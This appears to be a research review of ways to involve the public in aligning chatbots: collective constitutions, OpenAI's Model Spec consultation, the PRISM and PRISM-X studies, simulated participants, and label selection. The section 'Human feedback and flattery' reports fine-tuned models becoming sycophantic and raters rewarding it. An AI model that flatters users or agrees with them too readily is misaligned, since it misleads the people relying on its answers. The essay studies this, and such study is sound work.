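Huang and colleagues also did not directly test how well the model followed its principles, and treated the differences in behaviour as preliminary evidence that it did. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested adherence one principle at a time. The models they trained did well on negatively worded principles, which say what to avoid, but struggled with positively worded ones. Over half of the public's principles are positively worded. The finding may not apply to Anthropic's models, since Kyrychenko and colleagues trained their own, but it raises the possibility that the public's constitution is harder for a model to follow than the developer's.

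They also found that 15 of the 58 principles in an existing constitution were enough to maintain strong safety and reasoning scores. Matching the Standard constitution idea for idea may therefore have been unnecessary, and a shorter list would have been easier for participants to check.

Konya and colleagues instead have the public decide what a chatbot should achieve and experts write specific rules for achieving it. For conversations about mental health, they gathered opinions from about 300 Americans, had seven experts refine the resulting objectives, and had about 300 people vote on the new wording. At least 96 per cent supported each set of objectives. The experts then wrote the rules, and a language model scored 65 chatbot replies against them. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' judgements of how well the replies served the objectives.

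This leaves the model less room to interpret, and the second vote lets the public check the researchers' editing, which Huang and colleagues' process did not allow. The approach also gives the experts considerable power, and Konya and colleagues write that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies".

### What the companies did with public input

At least one idea from the experiment, chosen by Anthropic, reached a commercial product. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the research on Collective Constitutional AI.

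OpenAI has consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes early pilot studies with about 1,000 people that informed some changes. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so the figure may overstate how well the text itself matches public opinion.

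Judging specific answers avoids some of the vagueness of abstract principles, but someone must then work out a general rule from the rankings. OpenAI had both a researcher and an automated system try this. For one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated system did not.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to summaries in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), one change it adopted was to clarify that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. OpenAI rejected a request to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, citing the risk of mass manipulation, and postponed a request to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had better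 safeguards. Both requests had considerable support among participants.

There are good reasons to be cautious about both requests, and participants who ranked single answers had little reason to think about large-scale manipulation. But OpenAI kept the final decision and was most willing to accept input that clarified its existing policy. It lists legitimacy as a limitation of the study, because people may find a largely automated process hard to interpret. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised them as their own.

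## PRISM: 1,500 people from 75 countries, and their simulated copies

PRISM's participants talked to the models directly, on subjects they chose, whereas the raters in DICES judged conversations that other people had started, and Huang and colleagues' participants voted on rules in the abstract. Each PRISM participant first filled in a survey and wrote two short texts, one describing their values and the other instructing an AI how to behave. Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

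A participant typed an opening message, saw answers from up to four of the 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, and the dataset links each score to the profile of the person who gave it. Scores indicate how strongly someone prefers one answer to another, which a choice between the two would not, but two people who like an answer equally may score it differently.

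### Who asks, and who decides

Kirk and colleagues used the data for three case studies. In the first, they grouped opening messages into 22 topics and checked whether a participant's background predicted the topic. Women and non-binary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But only 11 per cent of the links they tested between a trait and a topic were significant (chance alone would produce about 1 per cent). Participants with very different backgrounds often asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still differed in which answers they preferred.

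The second case study ranked the models by participants' ratings, and the order depended on which participants were included. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of these shifts are probably noise, since random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. The ranking also depended on the subject, with Zephyr-7b, a small open model, doing well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 showing the opposite pattern.

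The third is closest to a decision a developer might face. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a panel of participants, let it pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the US sample, small panels were more likely to pick a poor model, and panels of 100 men served the population less well than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants served the whole population better on average than representative ones, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them, but they left non-white people worse off.

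No single model would have been most people's first choice. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three others picked at random, participants rated it highest only 45 per cent of the time. If all four had been equally popular, each would have been rated highest 25 per cent of the time.

These panels chose among finished models, so the case study doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model on one group's ratings. It is still a demanding test for simulation, because a simulated panel protects non-white users only if its non-white members prefer the same models as real non-white participants.

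### Being asked and being heard

Kirk and colleagues also recruited people because they see participation as a matter of justice, a reason that doesn't depend on any of these results. People whose writing developers collect from the internet contribute to a model too, but without being asked. Participants can bring knowledge of what they and their communities need, but the developers who use the data decide whether to listen. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation in PRISM remains thin, since the people whose feedback improves a model don't usually share in the profits.

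PRISM also recruited only people who spoke English and did online crowdwork. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, note that over 65 per cent of participants were white and more than 40 per cent came from the United States or Britain. The national skew was partly deliberate, because Kirk and colleagues wanted census-matched samples of 300 people, which their recruitment platform offered only for those two countries. Still, someone who speaks only Hindi or Portuguese had no chance to take part, so the argument from justice doesn't help them.

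Agarwal and colleagues reach such people indirectly. They took 2,000 respondents in 20 countries from a long-running, face-to-face international survey of values and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic questions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In blind comparisons, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged models trained on these replies more representative of their country's values than the alternatives. But they were asked which reply was more typical of the country, and a reply can seem typical because it is a stereotype. The survey respondents had also never said how a chatbot should talk to them.

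There is some evidence that participants care how a developer learns their preferences. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries. On a 100-point acceptability scale, they rated an AI that adapts to them using their ratings of its answers at about 73, and one that uses their demographics at about 61. The question was about personalised chatbots, and they might feel differently about simulated participants, but persona prompts typically rely on demographics, which they found less acceptable.

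### The same people, with GPT-4o in their place

The main purpose of PRISM-X was to find out whether models trained on these people's ratings served them better, and whether simulated participants would have given the same verdict. Each person talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, without knowing which was which:

- a generic version, as Meta released it
- a pooled version, which had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings
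- a personalised version, which had also learned a separate adjustment for each participant
- a prompted version, which received a description of the participant

Each participant held four conversations on different subjects and ranked the models each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o then simulated every participant, using their demographics and the two texts they had written in 2023. Most participants (92 per cent) agreed that their old instructions still reflected what they wanted. In one condition, GPT-4o read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

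Aggregate accuracy was very high. The overall strength of preference for each model correlated at 0.99 with the human result when GPT-4o read the human conversations, and at 0.98 when it held its own. Individual accuracy was much lower. Kirk and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models make six pairs, so

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

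Identical rankings score 1, and random rankings score 0 on average. As a benchmark, the team compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own slider ratings.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 4.7 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, reading the human conversations | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40% |
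| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32% |
| Chance | 0 | 3 | 25% |

People contradicted themselves on about one pair in five, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to score perfectly. But GPT-4o, in its own conversations, got on average only a third of a pair more right than guessing would.

### How the total can be right when the individuals are wrong

The correlation of 0.98 rests on only four points, one per model, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Errors about individuals can also cancel out in the total. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 45 per cent of the time and the model listed last only 7 per cent, compared with 24 and 29 per cent for people. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order for every trial, so each model benefited equally often and the bias nearly vanished from the total, but it still distorted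 many of the individual rankings.

People and GPT-4o also both favoured long answers. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two fine-tuned models, and people ranked the models in close to that order. A simulation that favoured length and ignored the participant's profile could therefore have produced a similar ranking. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests on personality questionnaires, where models often achieved a low average error while staying close to the population's typical answers, regardless of whom they were meant to imitate.

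These errors matter more for pluralistic alignment, where the aim is to find out who is badly served by the popular choice. A developer who only wants to know which of four models is most popular may not mind them.

The conversations differed even more than the rankings. Given the same instructions as the participants, GPT-4o tended to raise stock debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration, which a model with safety training tends not to raise. Only they discussed events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated participants also resembled one another far more than real people did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied the most.

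The simulated participants also changed how the models behaved. They were polished and talkative, and they flattered the chatbot, which 90 per cent of the real users never did. In conversations with real users, when either the user or the chatbot became more agreeable, the other tended to follow in the next turn. With simulated participants, the chatbot became less agreeable after the user became more agreeable. A developer who uses simulated participants to test whether a chatbot and its user increasingly flatter each other over a long conversation could therefore get the wrong answer.

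### Would a newer simulation do better?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues call their method "relatively naive". Newer models seem to help, though not by much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. They scored resemblance to human users out of 100, combining behaviour, task success and ratings of the service. GPT-4o scored 71.2, the newer GPT-5.1 73.5, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, 76.0. Separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Among other developers' models, more capable ones were not reliably better at imitating people. However, customer-service tasks such as booking a flight are very different from arguing about abortion, and models have improved further since.

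Better information about each person may improve simulated copies more than a better model would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who built simulated participants from interviews. These scored 0.83 on a standard American social survey, where 1 means a copy matches a person's answers as well as the person matches their own earlier answers. Simulations based on demographics alone scored 0.74. But a developer has to interview someone before building such a copy, so this approach extends what real people contribute but still requires recruiting them.

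### What training on people's ratings achieved

On a 100-point scale, participants in PRISM-X rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the generic one, the personalised model 5.8 points higher, and the prompted model 3.6 points lower. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on everybody's ratings, and tailoring the model to each person added little.

The experiment can't show that the diversity of PRISM's participants gave the pooled model its advantage, because Kirk and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on ratings from a narrow group or on simulated ratings. Any extra human feedback on conversations of this kind might have worked as well. The pooled model's longer answers also explained much of its advantage.

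Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran part of the missing comparison. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulated users, then tested the trained assistants with 283 real people. When the simulated user was a model told to play the role, training brought no detectable gain: people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51 per cent of the time. When it was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, the figure was 58 per cent. On a separate automated benchmark, giving the role-playing model personas helped but did not close the gap with the fine-tuned one, and using a larger role-playing model did not help. In every case other language models scored the conversations with simulated users, so the experiment tested simulated users as conversation partners and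 not as a source of preferences.

The best evidence that simulated preferences are useful comes from Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*. They generated over a million synthetic preferences and used them to train a model to infer what a user likes from a few of that user's choices. Real users preferred its answers to those of unpersonalised models 70 per cent of the time. Training on simulated people can therefore help real ones, at least when the real user then supplies some choices. However, Singh and colleagues deliberately used general questions rather than the controversial ones that PRISM was designed to collect.

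### Human feedback and flattery

Real people's ratings also have a drawback. Both fine-tuned models in PRISM-X became more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Their sycophancy, as scored by GPT-5.4, rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rewarded sycophancy, with each extra point associated with a rating 2.25 points higher when length and other traits were held constant. Simulated participants rewarded it about as much as people did when ranking the models, so replacing the people with simulations would not have removed the incentive.

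The strength of the incentive depends on whom a developer asks, and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human feedback. For each, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in an early Anthropic dataset rated by crowdworkers and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers. It was 1.5 in Community Alignment, a large five-country dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

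The contrast was sharper when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative groups of raters may be better at penalising misplaced agreement. That would be a good practical reason to recruit a broad sample, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the raters may not be the cause.

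### Spending a small number of human labels well

If simulations are right about some people and wrong about others, a developer could use AI labels for most comparisons and pay people for the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to choose which ones. For each person and pair of answers, the model in training gives a probability p that the person prefers the first answer, and three other models give an average probability q. The expected error of the AI label is then

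q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

If p is 0.9 and the other models average 0.5, the expected error is 0.41, and a human label is worth buying. If the other models all give 0.9 too, the expected error falls to 0.09. The method also gives extra weight to people the AI labels represent badly, and to any group the developer wants to prioritise.

Ding and colleagues trained one model only on AI labels and another only on correct ones, then compared how well they predicted preferences. Correcting the AI labels in a well-chosen 20 per cent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between the two models. An existing selection method, BAL-PM, closed 50 to 59 per cent with the same number of corrected labels.

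However, the correct labels used in training all came from Singh and colleagues' synthetic personas, whose preferences a language model had assigned. Ding and colleagues used answers from 3,130 real American survey respondents only to test which labels the method would select. Thirteen real people also ranked some of the trained models' replies by how well they suited the synthetic personas. Guerdan and colleagues also used language models to produce the "human" ratings when they tested their correction method on PRISM. The 20 per cent figure may not hold for real participants, who are less consistent than a model's labels and harder to predict from a profile.

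The selection rule can also miss confident errors that the models share, a problem that synthetic people are unlikely to reveal. The rule selects comparisons where the models are uncertain or disagree with each other. If all four models confidently predict that a devout participant will prefer one answer, but she prefers the other, the expected error is low and the method is unlikely to select that comparison for her to label. Reserving some of the human labels for randomly chosen comparisons would catch some of these cases.
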